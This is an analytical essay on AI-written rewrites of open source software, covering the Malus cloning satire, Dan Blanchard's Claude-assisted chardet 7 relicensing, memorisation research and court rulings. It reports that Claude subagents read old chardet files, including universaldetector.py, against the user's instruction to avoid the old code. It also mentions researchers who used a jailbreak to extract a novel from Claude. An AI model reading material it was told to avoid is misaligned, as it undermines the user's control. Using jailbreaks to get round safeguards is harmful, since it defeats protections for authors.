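If copyright is a moral right, a clone can wrong a maintainer even if it does no damage to open source as a whole. On stage, Ayrey takes this position and tells Nolan that he can't just profit from other people's labour. But by the same principle, Phoenix seems to have done wrong too, though its BIOS helped to make computers cheaper and few programmers regard it as a thief. A defender of the moral view could reply that open source developers ask for much less than IBM did. They let everyone use the code and want only credit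 or, under copyleft, that others share their changes. Malus charges money to remove those modest obligations. This moral complaint is reasonable but hard to turn into a legal one, because even the French right to be named belongs to the author of a particular work and probably wouldn't cover a program that contains none of that author's expression.

If copyright is an economic tool, cloning matters only if it reduces the amount of useful software people write. A company that sells a program has reason to invest less in it if anyone can clone it for a few dollars. Many open source developers don't sell copies at all, and for them copyright can be a nuisance. Ayrey's example was the programmers at MIT who wanted to give their software away. After the US Copyright Act of 1976 made copyright automatic, they needed a licence to do what they had been doing freely.

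One of his examples was *Spacewar!*, which he dated to the 1970s and called the world's first video game. Programmers at MIT finished it in 1962, and a few simple computer games came before it. The earlier date strengthens his argument, because people had been sharing the game for well over a decade before the 1976 Act.

On the economic view, clones may do little harm to permissively licensed projects whose authors mainly want their code to be used. Copyleft projects have more to lose, because a company with a clone could keep its improvements to itself. But companies that avoid the AGPL would get software they can use. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

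The speed of AI matters much more on the economic view. If taking a maintainer's ideas without credit is wrong in itself, it is equally wrong whether the work lasts four years or ten minutes. Speed affects how often people do it and how much damage it causes, which are economic questions. American law, going by *Feist*, is based on the economic view. Ayrey and Nolan move between the two views, so their talk is more persuasive as a story about unfairness than as a case for any particular reform.

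### What Ayrey and Nolan say off stage

Nolan plays a character in the talk, and much of what he says is meant to sound bad. When Ayrey asks whether cloning is ethical, Nolan answers that the real question is whether they can get rich from it. When Ayrey calls it exploitative, he says, "if we don't do it, someone else will". He adds that real companies are already discussing the idea and that AI models may have become good enough in the previous six months. He also says he chose the FOSDEM legal track because his future customers' lawyers would be there.

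PC Gamer rightly objected that "someone else will" can "never be a moral justification", while accepting that it might be true. If other people will clone open source anyway, refusing to do it may not save anyone's project, but that doesn't make it right to take the money. PC Gamer recognised that the line came from a mock argument, and Ayrey and Nolan evidently wanted the audience to find it feeble. They did seem to believe that other people would clone open source, and MongoDB had given them some reason to.

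Nolan, who studies the political economy of open source, gave 404 Media a different reason for taking payments. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, he said that tech workers had largely dismissed his earlier research. In his view, they felt "too special and too unique and too intelligent" to be laid off. He expected them to dismiss a mere satire too.

This is a warning to developers about their jobs, and it hardly mentions copyright. Nolan briefly touches on the same warning in the talk, when he says that layoffs over the previous three years had fallen heavily on the people who manage open source work inside companies. He says this in character too, but it is close to his own field and he probably meant it.

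His reason explains why the service had to work, but it is less clear that he had to charge for it. He and Ayrey could have cloned packages for free and let anyone test the results. Charging shows that two people can run cloning as a business with an ordinary payment processor, which a free demonstration wouldn't show. But they also earn money in the way Ayrey condemns on stage, and they don't seem to have said publicly what they do with it.

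Near the end of the talk, Nolan's character asks what tools or system could stop him, and Ayrey's character has no answer. Nolan and Ayrey then played a video with a passage from Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan* about a turkey. Every day that people feed it, the turkey grows more certain that they are its friends, until the farmer kills it on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. PC Gamer took this to mean that AI will do to open source what the farmer does to the turkey. The passage also fits the argument about the speed of rewriting. Copyleft licences held up for decades while rewriting was slow, but that is poor evidence that they will hold up now that it is fast.

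## The case that AI rewriting is legitimate: the chardet release

Dan Blanchard had wanted to change chardet's licence since at least 2014. Mark Pilgrim wrote the library in 2006 by translating Mozilla's C++ detector into Python, and released it under the LGPL. The LGPL is less strict than the GPL because its sharing rule covers changes to the library but not closed programs that only use it. Pilgrim deleted his online accounts in 2011. Other developers kept the project going, and Blanchard took over in 2012.

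Blanchard couldn't change the licence alone because he owned only part of the code. Debian, a Linux distribution that records who owns the software it ships, lists chardet's owners as Netscape, the Mozilla Foundation, Pilgrim, Blanchard and another maintainer, Ian Cordasco. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), an article for the Linux news site LWN, reports that Blanchard wrote in 2021 that there was no way to relicense chardet: "Believe me, if we could, I would."

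Chardet had already lost users because of its licence, the LGPL. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open source projects, decided that its projects shouldn't release software that needed chardet. This affected projects that used requests, a popular Python library that depended on chardet. The developers of requests eventually switched to charset-normalizer, a rival under the MIT licence. *Switch LGPL'd chardet for MIT licensed charset_normalizer* explained that people who bundled requests into a single program couldn't tell whether the LGPL then covered the whole program.

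The licence also kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with every copy of the language. According to Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy*, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, asked him about adding it in 2015, but the LGPL ruled it out. The MIT licence might not strictly have qualified either. Meeker notes in *The Chardet Controversy* that Python's published policy names only the Apache licence and one other, though she expects MIT would cause no trouble.

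Blanchard also had a technical reason for a rewrite. On his enlarged set of test files, version 5.2.0 got 65% right and handled 55 files a second. Version 6.0.0, which he released on 22 February 2026, got 88% right but handled only 11 files a second, because every new language added detectors that each had to read the whole text. He started again from scratch three days later.

### Five days with Claude Code

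Blanchard typed his requirements on his phone. The new version had to keep the name chardet and the same public functions, so other programs could use it without changes. It also had to be fast, accurate and free of dependencies, with no code from GPL or LGPL sources. Claude turned the list into a design and then a plan. Blanchard gave Claude an empty repository and told it not to look at the old code. He reviewed and tested the results but did not write the code by hand.

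By Blanchard's account, the work took five days, and Claude wrote the whole detection engine on the first day. He maintains chardet in his spare time and thinks the rewrite would have taken him months at best if he had done it alone. He also thought people would more readily accept Claude's code as independent than his own, because he had been reading the old version for more than a decade.

Blanchard describes the process as an approximation of clean-room design. He wrote the specification and Claude wrote the program, but the separation was imperfect. On the first day, one of Claude's subagents (helper sessions that the main session starts) tried to list the files in an old copy of chardet on his computer. He refused permission and moved the new repository elsewhere.

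His published log includes five later sessions in which Claude did read old files. He had asked it to in three of them, because he wanted the new version to sort encodings into the same historical groups as 6.0.0 and thought two files about preparing language data would be useful. In a fourth, Claude looked up the old function signatures to run a speed comparison.

The most serious leak came on 27 February, after the new engine was finished. While Claude was adding support for some old options, its subagents fetched all of universaldetector.py, a 567-line file that ran the old detection process, although Blanchard had not asked them to. The log has no session in which Claude opened the files that did the detecting, such as the state machines and frequency tables, but Blanchard concedes that Claude knew a good deal about them from its training data.

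When Pilgrim objected to the new licence in March, Blanchard replied that he had started "with no access to the old source tree". This claim was too strong, because the published plan referred to one of the old files, as Willison (2026) soon noticed in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Outsiders know about the worst leak only because Blanchard later released the complete transcripts.

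Blanchard's main defence is that the files Claude read were mostly his own work, which he can license as he likes. For universaldetector.py he relies on git blame, a command that shows who last changed each line. It attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. But git blame attributes a line to the last person who changed it even if they only renamed a variable, and Blanchard had modernised the names throughout chardet in 2017. He acknowledges that the file still contained design patterns from Mozilla. His claim to own the three data files is stronger, because he wrote two of them alone and almost all of the third.

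### What the similarity score measures

Blanchard replied to Pilgrim that he had compared the old and new code with JPlag, a tool universities use to catch students who copy each other's programs, and had found a maximum similarity of 1.29%.

JPlag turns each program into a list of tokens. Each token records only the kind of step the code performs, such as starting a loop, calling a function or storing a value. The list leaves out names, comments and layout, so renaming every variable makes no difference. JPlag then looks for runs of tokens that occur in both lists, ignores very short runs, and calculates how much of the programs the remaining runs cover. The average score compares the matches with the size of both programs together, and the maximum compares them with the smaller program alone.

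Blanchard later ran JPlag on pairs of versions from the library's whole history. These are some of his results:

| Versions | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, JPlag found three matching runs with 47 tokens in total. The maximum similarity of 1.30% implies that the new version has about 3,600 tokens (47 ÷ 0.013). The average similarity of 0.04% means very little because version 6.0.0 contains more than 280,000 lines of generated language data, which make almost any match look tiny. The same data brought the average for 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 down to 3.3%, even though Blanchard had carried the detection code over unchanged.

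The three matches are trivial. One pairs two blocks of import statements that load different things. Another pairs the code that sets up the command-line tool in each version. In the third, a list of language codes happens to have the same pattern as a row of settings that all start as "false".

So chardet 7 is not a lightly edited copy. It is harder to tell from the score whether it is independent, because JPlag can't match a program to a thoroughly restyled version of it. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity would be low, but most people would still say the new code came from the old.

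A milder example in Blanchard's own table is version 3.0.0, which updated the same code with tidier names and a few new features. Nobody claimed that it was independent, yet it scored only 36.5% against the version before it. A score of 1.3% is far lower, but the scale clearly doesn't run evenly from "copied" to "independent".

JPlag also missed material that Claude took from the old version. Its matches don't include the historical groups of encodings, which are the same in both versions because Blanchard asked for that. A second tool, Copydetect, which compares short fingerprints of the text in each file, found a table of encoding names and their modern equivalents in both versions. Blanchard writes that any developer would arrive at this table from the Unicode standard. Judging by his log, a simpler explanation is that the subagents copied out a table of this kind when they read universaldetector.py.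 That would probably do no legal harm, since chardet's changelog credits Blanchard himself with adding the renaming feature in 2022, but it would mean he made an honest mistake about where the table came from.

The design is better evidence, because a restyled copy would have kept the old version's structure. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each of which read the text byte by byte and kept a running score for its own encoding. The new one sends the text through twelve stages in order, and each stage either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates for the next. For example, the old version used handwritten tables of permitted byte sequences to check whether text was valid in a Chinese or Japanese encoding, while the new one tries to decode the text with Python and sees whether that fails. Blanchard also compared chardet 7 with detectors from Google, IBM and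 Firefox, and found that they filter and score candidates in broadly similar ways.

### The release and what followed

Chardet 7.0.0 probably came out late on 3 March 2026 in American time, when it was already 4 March in UTC, the international standard time. Willison, writing on 5 March, dated the release to 3 March, while the *chardet* page on piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists it under 4 March. Some later releases also appear on piwheels a day after their changelog dates, which is consistent with a time difference. Blanchard's changelog dates 7.0.0 to 2 March, most likely a date left over from the trial version that piwheels lists under that day. Pilgrim objected on 4 March, about a day after the release.

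The speed claim has changed several times. In the release note, Blanchard put the new version at 41 times the speed of 6.0.0. Three weeks later PyPI's *chardet*, the library's page on the public registry for Python packages, listed 582 files a second against 12 for 6.0.0, which is about 48 times the speed, though Blanchard rounded it up to 50. After months of further tuning, the page now lists 359 times. All these figures are relative to 6.0.0, which was unusually slow and less than two weeks old when Blanchard replaced it. Anyone moving from 5.2.0, the current version from 2023 until that February, got closer to ten times the speed. That is still a large gain, and the new version was also much more accurate.

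On 24 March, with version 7.3.0, Blanchard replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't require users to credit the author. He switched because people doubted whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-written code, and a licence with no conditions works the same either way. He also applied 0BSD to all the earlier 7.x versions and edited the changelog to match. Its entry for 7.0.0 now reads "0BSD-licensed", while a copy of the original release note, *pypi chardet 7.0.0*, still has "MIT-licensed".

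Luka Kladaric, in ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, counted 242 comments in the GitHub argument, where some people compared Blanchard to a sex offender or offered to pay for lawsuits. Kladaric disapproved of the abuse but thought Blanchard had made a mistake by keeping the name: "the value isn't in the code – the value is in the name". Corbet also thought that a new module called something like "detectchar" would have drawn far less criticism.

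Blanchard agrees that a new name would have avoided most of the trouble. He kept the old one because chardet had 130 million downloads a month, and users would get the faster version with their next update. Many would never have moved to a package with a different name. That is a good reason to release the technical upgrade under the old name, but it meant the licence changed by default too. The package tracker ecosyste.ms lists automated proposals to move projects to chardet 7, some from versions as old as 3.0.4. A developer who accepts one of these also accepts the new licence, perhaps without noticing.

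In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Feldroy (2026) traces a warning in Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates, to a dependency that required an older version of chardet. Feldroy had been eager to try the rewrite, but because of the licence dispute, updating "wasn't as easy as changing a number".

By the summer, pepy.tech's *chardet*, a page of download statistics, showed 192 million downloads in 30 days. Over the previous quarter, version 7.4.3 had 39.5% of downloads, only slightly more than the 36.9% for the old LGPL version 5.2.0. The people still using 5.2.0 are not necessarily protesting, because many projects fix the version of each dependency and rarely change it. The counts also include automated test systems, which may download the same package many times a day.

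Blanchard still leads the project. He released version 7.7.0 on 18 October 2026, still under 0BSD, according to CERN's *chardet 7.7.0* (2026), a copy of the package's registry page. Several other developers have contributed fixes to the new code, and most changelog entries are labelled "via Claude". There is no sign that Python has added chardet to its standard library. Corbet predicted in March that the new licence would stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, and so far it has, with no public record of a lawsuit.

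### Rewriting as a free software tradition

Defenders of the rewrite start from the principle in *Baker v. Selden* that anyone may reproduce what a work does. They add that free software itself began this way. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and writes as antirez, gives the fullest version of this argument.

In the 1980s Richard Stallman and other programmers set out to rebuild the tools of Unix, a proprietary operating system, as free software called GNU. As antirez tells it, Stallman asked them to work from what each tool did, without looking at its code. He also wanted each new tool to differ from the original, such as by being faster or having more features. These differences made GNU better and gave it a defence if the owners of Unix ever sued. Linus Torvalds then wrote Linux after studying Minix, a small Unix-like system whose licence was restrictive at the time.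 Andrew Tanenbaum, who wrote Minix, criticised the design of Linux in a famous argument but did not accuse Torvalds of copying.

Many developers who now object to AI rewrites cheered for GNU, and antirez thinks they should apply the same rule to both. He believes a rule has to hold whether or not people like the result, so it doesn't matter to him that GNU gave people freedoms Unix had denied them, while chardet 7 drops a condition that protected those freedoms. This seems right about copyright, because a rewrite's legality doesn't depend on whether it is freer than the original. But a developer can consistently accept that both rewrites are lawful and admire only GNU.

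The comparison is weaker when it comes to exposure to the original code. Stallman told his programmers to avoid the Unix code, and antirez can only guess that many of them had seen it anyway. Blanchard had worked on the old chardet for over a decade, and Pilgrim bases his objection on that exposure.

Blanchard answers that clean-room design is "a means to an end, not the end itself". Its purpose is to produce code that isn't a copy, so if the code can be shown to be independent, it doesn't matter what the programmer remembers. Similarly, antirez calls a clean room "just an optimization in case of litigation". Willison recalls a commenter who pointed out that the opposite rule would be absurd, because Blanchard's years of volunteer work on chardet would bar him from ever writing another encoding detector.

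Two well-known figures in open source licensing came to similar conclusions. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, said that nobody had identified protected material from the old chardet in the new version and that he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, though he wouldn't have chosen the MIT licence himself. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, advised against rejecting an AI-written program over legal risk if someone has verified that it has little in common with other works. Both opinions depend on what people have found in the code so far, so a new discovery could change them.

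Judging only the result makes the verdict depend heavily on how the old and new code are compared. Critics can check more when a maintainer publishes every transcript and every match, as Blanchard did, than when someone publishes only a low JPlag score. The score has already become a standard defence. In *Grit*, a June 2026 discussion about an AI rewrite of the version-control program Git, the project's author cited a maximum similarity of under 1.8% and said that antirez had summed up the situation well.

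Even antirez doesn't defend every rewrite. He thinks that translating code mechanically into another language, or changing it just enough to look different, is the kind of bad faith that courts try to spot. He describes two acceptable methods. One is the method Malus uses, with a specification and a fresh session. In the other, the AI is given the original code and is told to stay as far from it as possible, and the result is then checked for anything too similar. He calls this second method "apparently less rigorous" but potentially very good in practice. Ayrey warned about it on stage, so the people who think rewriting is lawful don't agree on how to do it safely.

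The last argument for AI rewriting is that it can also produce open versions of closed software. Large companies could always afford to copy other people's systems, antirez writes, and now small groups can copy theirs. He suggests that AI could reverse-engineer hardware makers' closed drivers and write open ones for Linux. Hobbyists have since used AI to build replacements for some of Adobe's programs.

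This is a real benefit, but large companies can clone open source packages more easily than small groups can clone the companies' closed programs. An AI that clones an open source package can read its code, documentation and tests. For a closed program it usually has only the finished product, and the licence may forbid reverse engineering. The program's owner is also more likely to have lawyers than an open source maintainer is.

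### Ronacher and Willison

Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, supports the rewrite but admits that he is biased, because he had wanted chardet moved off the LGPL for years. *AI And The Ship of Theseus* (Ronacher, 2026) discusses the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Ronacher finds chardet an easier case, because if you throw away all the code and start again, "it's a new ship", even if it behaves the same and carries the old name.

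Ronacher wrote this on 5 March, before Blanchard had published his log, and believed that Claude had seen only the test suite and the public functions. The log shows that it saw more. His conclusion could still hold, since the new design is so different, but "throw away all code" slightly overstates what happened, because Claude kept some of the old data.

He writes that copyleft depends on "copyrights and friction", and that AI has removed much of the friction. He has started his own replacement for readline, a GPL library that handles typed commands. He welcomes the change because he thinks the GPL restricts sharing, but he accepts that it probably feels bad to have your work rewritten and your authorship wiped out. He also notices a double standard at Vercel, which happily used AI to rebuild the command shell bash but got upset when someone did the same to its own web framework, Next.js.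 He expects few of these disputes to reach court, because both sides will be afraid of setting a precedent.

Willison is less certain. He was "leaning towards the idea that the rewrite is legitimate" but found the arguments on both sides "entirely credible". His doubts concern Blanchard's long exposure to the code, the old file in Claude's plan, the model's training and the reuse of the name. He also notes that Pilgrim's version was itself a translation of Mozilla's code. Mozilla's licence allowed this, so it doesn't weaken Pilgrim's legal position.

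Unlike Ronacher, Willison expects a serious court case. He thinks it will come when companies with the money to sue discover that others can rebuild their closed products in the same way.

### How chardet differs from Malus

When 404 Media asked Blanchard about Malus, he said that "the main obstacles" to rewriting software had always been "time and money", not licences. Ayrey and Nolan's talk starts from the same premise. Blanchard also said that, as a professional software engineer, he didn't love the danger to businesses that sell software, but he saw no way of "putting the genie back in the bottle".

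| | chardet 7 | Malus |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | The project's own maintainer, unpaid and in his spare time | A company that need have no connection to the packages it clones |
| What the model saw | Requirements, several old files, and chardet in its training data | A specification, plus whatever the model learned in training |
| Package name | Kept, so the new version replaced the old one | Left with the original, which carries on as before |
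| Result | Public code under 0BSD | Code for a paying customer, who can keep it private |

Blanchard's years of work give him a better moral claim than a stranger would have, but legally they help him only with the parts he wrote himself. A court would treat Pilgrim's code the same way whether Blanchard or Malus copied it.

Blanchard's rewrite has much better evidence of independence than Malus's rewrites do, because anyone can read his transcripts and compare the two versions of chardet. Malus's stated process keeps its writing agent further from the original than Blanchard kept Claude, but nobody outside Malus can confirm that it follows this process.

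Because chardet 7 kept the original name, it went to millions of computers through ordinary updates. Malus has never had that reach, and in April Nolan told 404 Media that it had made "probably hundreds" of dollars. Chardet 7 also ended maintenance of the LGPL version, because Blanchard now works on the new one. When a customer uses Malus, the original project loses perhaps one user and is otherwise unaffected.

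Both remove copyleft, but anyone can still read, use and improve Blanchard's version. A company can now build a closed product from it without sharing its changes, which the LGPL would have prevented. The new licence also allows forks under the LGPL, and one developer has published one. PyPI's *chardet-rust* page carries a warning that the chardet 7.0 rewrite is "an AI experiment".

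## The case that a model trained on open source cannot work in a clean room

Phoenix could find engineers who had never read IBM's BIOS, because most programmers hadn't. It is much harder to find an AI model that wasn't trained on a popular open source package. Companies that build large models collect public code in bulk to train them, and open source code is nearly all public. A model that writes good JavaScript probably learned some of it from lodash.

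A specification that describes only the package's behaviour, with no code or hint of structure, isn't enough. The writing agent may still have the original in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces. Starting a new session clears the prompt but leaves the weights unchanged. If Malus uses one model for both roles, it is rather as if Phoenix had asked the engineer who read IBM's code to write the new version too. Using another company's model for the writing would help little if that company also trained on public code.

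The specification can also cue the model to reproduce the original code, because a clone has to keep the names that other programs use. For example, lodash has a function called debounce, which delays an action until a burst of requests has stopped. Its specification must mention the options "leading", "trailing" and "maxWait", which also appear in the original code. A more exact specification makes the clone a better replacement, but it also gives the model more of these cues.

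A human writer can at least swear in court that they never read the original. Model developers rarely publish a full list of their training data, and a model's answers about its training data are unreliable. *Re: LLM based rewrites* (Anvin, 2026), a message to the Linux kernel's mailing list, gives a strict definition of a clean-room rewrite. One of the two teams must be certified "to have never seen the code in question", and outsiders must be able to audit everything the teams tell each other. Malus doesn't meet this definition, since it hasn't named its models or published what its agents receive.

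*GPL Violation as a Service*, a personal blog post, applies the objection to Malus by name and calls it "a fragile claim" that a language model's "text translation" amounts to a clean-room rewrite. Translation is a good description of what a model does with the original code in its prompt, but it fits Malus less well if the writing agent really gets only a specification.

### Pilgrim and the free software organisations

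Mark Pilgrim argued in his complaint about chardet, "No right to relicense this project", that the LGPL requires modified versions to stay under the LGPL. He said the maintainers' claim of a complete rewrite was "irrelevant" because they had "ample exposure" to the old code. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights.

Pilgrim objected to Blanchard's exposure to the original code and didn't mention Claude's training. His argument has a gap, because the LGPL's sharing rule applies only if the new version contains protected material from the old one. Exposure makes copying possible but doesn't show that it happened. Still, his remark about the code generator leads to the objection about training. If Blanchard knew the code too well to work in a clean room, he couldn't fix that by giving the job to a model trained on it.

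Zoë Kooyman, executive director of the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL and LGPL, told the technology site The Register that there is nothing "clean" about a model that "has ingested the code it is being asked to reimplement", according to *AI can rewrite open source code but can it rewrite the license* (2026). Her objection to the term "clean room" is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether chardet 7 infringes anyone's copyright.

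The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft licences, has been more cautious. Bradley Kuhn announced that he was leading its analysis of chardet and would publish the results, but warned that this would take a long time. No results appear to have come out yet. He hasn't said that the new licence is invalid, but he advised anyone who used chardet commercially to call their lawyer in the meantime.

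Claude's training was one of Willison's doubts about the rewrite. He thought the old chardet was very likely in the training data, but noted that outsiders couldn't confirm it. Blanchard later questioned Claude about chardet and got good evidence that it was.

### How a model memorises code

During training, a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely next time. Most of what the model learns is general, because learning a pattern that occurs in thousands of files improves many more predictions than learning a detail from one file.

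A model can memorise a passage that recurs in its training data without anyone deciding to store it. Training on each copy adjusts the weights to make that exact sequence a little more likely, until the likeliest continuation of the passage's first line is its second. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that, on average, models produced a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation also increases with model size, and that prompting with a longer extract from the original brings out more memorised text.

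Left-pad is therefore a likely candidate. News sites and blogs printed its eleven lines in 2016, when its deletion broke a lot of software. JavaScript programmers also sometimes upload their dependencies folder with their own code, which puts more copies of popular packages in public repositories. Model developers try to remove duplicates before training, but they can miss copies with small changes or different surrounding text. An obscure package may exist in only one repository, so it may appear in the training data once or not at all.

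The packages companies depend on most are therefore also the ones a model is most likely to have memorised. This may not matter much for a package as small as left-pad, but it matters for lodash, which is widely copied and large enough to contain many choices another programmer would have made differently.

Chardet was also widely copied. The developers of requests and of pip, Python's standard tool for installing packages, included complete copies in their own software for years. To test Claude's recall of chardet, Blanchard asked it to describe the library's design in as much detail as it could, without searching the web or opening any files.

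Claude knew a lot about the old version of chardet. It explained how the code sorts each byte into a class and uses a table to decide whether the next byte is allowed. It also traced two bytes through the rules for three encodings and explained how chardet uses character frequencies to choose between the encodings that remain. But it left out at least three detectors, got the relationships between detectors wrong and gave the wrong formula for confidence in UTF-8, the most common encoding on the web. It made up names, such as "ME_ONE", for states that are plain numbers in the code.

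Blanchard concludes that Claude understood the old design thoroughly but didn't have a reliable copy of the code. His test is better evidence for the understanding than for the lack of a copy, because he asked for a description. To test for memorised text, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. A model could get the list of detectors wrong and still complete the code for one of them exactly.

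The finished program is better evidence that Claude didn't reproduce Pilgrim's code. Copydetect, one of Blanchard's two comparison tools, found no match above its 25-token threshold between Pilgrim's version 1.0 and the new version. Blanchard had told Claude to avoid the old code, though, and he writes that such instructions reduce the chance of reproduction but don't eliminate it. Malus hasn't published the instructions it gives its writing agent.

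### How often models reproduce what they trained on

Researchers have measured memorisation in several ways, with very different results. To imitate ordinary programming, *LiCoEval* (Xu et al., 2025) gave 14 models the start of functions from real open source projects and compared their completions with existing code. It counted only "striking similarity", defined strictly enough to rule out independent creation. Even the best models produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models also failed to give the correct licence for that code, especially when the licence was copyleft.

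The 1% rate applies to each function, so a package with 300 functions would contain about three strikingly similar ones on average. If the functions were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is a rough estimate, because the rate would be higher for a much-copied package and lower for an obscure one. Still, a clone can be almost entirely new and contain a few copied functions.

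Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi tried to extract training data from StarCoder2, a family of code models, in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). StarCoder2's training data is public, so they could check the output against the originals. From the largest model, with 15 billion parameters, they recovered 54.9% of the training samples they had classed as extractable. After they trained it further on other code, the figure fell to 23.5%. Both percentages are shares of that selected set of samples, not of all the model's training data.

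Tso (2026), another kernel developer, noted in the same mailing-list discussion as Anvin that researchers had extracted 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result comes from *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), in which Ahmed and colleagues gave commercial models a short opening and then repeatedly asked them to continue. They had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, to get that much from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 77% and 70% of the book without one. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, and the researchers got only 4%.

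Few texts have as many copies online as *Harry Potter*, so these figures are weak evidence about an average package. They do show that a model can memorise a very long work almost word for word, and that models of the same generation differ greatly in how much memorised text they reproduce. All the models in these studies are now at least a generation old. Newer ones may be larger, which tends to increase memorisation, but their developers have also had more time to make them less likely to reproduce what they memorised.

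None of the three studies tested a writing agent that works from a specification. Both Salerno et al. and Ahmed et al. prompted the model with text from the original, which a proper specification wouldn't contain, so a clone should usually include much less memorised text than they extracted. *LiCoEval* comes closer because it prompts the model with a function's opening, which often gives the function's name and inputs, as a specification would. Together, the studies suggest that a clone is unlikely to reproduce the original wholesale, but that scattered copied passages are a realistic risk, mainly for popular packages.

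### Remembering code and copying it

Defenders of AI rewriting reply that knowing a work isn't the same as copying it. Programmers read other people's code and remember some of it, and nobody says that everything they write afterwards belongs to someone else. Blanchard's example is Henri Sivonen. He worked at Mozilla, which had made the detector that chardet descends from, but he wrote Firefox's new encoding detector from scratch.

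This is a good reply to the charge of infringement, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim to a clean room. Blanchard told Pilgrim that the traditional separation "did not exist here", and he defends the finished code instead. That defence is harder for Malus, because it advertises "Clean Room as a Service" and its customers can keep the code private, so the original's author may never get to compare the two.

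The comparison with human memory is also limited. A programmer who read lodash years ago might remember how debounce works and perhaps a clever line or two, but hardly anyone could write out 96% of a novel. And people can infringe copyright from memory without meaning to. In 1976 a US judge held that George Harrison had unconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord".

Bruce Perens, whom Blanchard quotes in his own defence, called AI "a blender that mixes something close to the sum of human knowledge". He argued that nobody could recognise the result as coming from any one source. That is probably true of most AI-written code, but the studies found exceptions, which are most likely for the popular packages people would most want to clone. Perens seems to allow for this, since his advice depended on someone verifying the result.

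A cloning service can easily check its output for copied code, because it can download the original. A comparison tool outside the writing session could look for long matching passages and reject any function that contains one. The agent should then write that function again from the specification without seeing the match, because otherwise it would be editing copied code to disguise it. Tso describes this as asking the model to "file off the serial number". He says people could do the same during a supposed clean-room project and would be hard to catch, but AI may make it easier on a large scale.

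A service could also use a model trained without known copyleft code. StarCoder2's training data is mainly code with a permissive licence or no licence, and it excludes projects identified as copyleft. A service could use such a model to clone a GPL package and let others search the training data for the original. But licence labels aren't always accurate. Requests has a permissive licence, but its old versions include chardet's LGPL code. StarCoder2 is also far weaker than the models people now use for programming. And it wouldn't help with left-pad or lodash, because their permissive licences make them the kind of code its training data includes.

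### What a model stores, according to courts in Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts considered whether an AI model can itself be a copy of works in its training data. Neither case was about software, but both are relevant to the claim that a writing agent has the original "inside" it.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that the lyrics had been copied both in the model, which had memorised them, and in the answers that contained them, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025). The court held that the German exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers assembling a training collection but not memorisation in the model.

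OpenAI argued that any use of the lyrics fell under that exception. According to the law firm CMS, the court found it enough that the model could produce something recognisable as the song, even though the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. The court granted most of GEMA's claims, including damages. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and MME (2026), another law firm, expects that the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice. There is no public sign of a decision yet.

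The English High Court had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* a week earlier, on 4 November. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

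The judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she reasoned that something stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy, so a model that had learned from Getty's pictures but "never contains or stores" them did not infringe in this way (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*).

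The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court considered a model that could reproduce the lyrics, whereas Stable Diffusion, on the facts before the English judge, stored no pictures. If Getty had shown that the model could reproduce particular photographs, the judge would have faced a different question. Studies like Ahmed and colleagues' could provide such evidence in a later case.

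Getty's appeal could change the English position. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it has never contained a copy of the work. The judge who granted permission to appeal in December 2025 said the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026. No judgment appears to be available yet.

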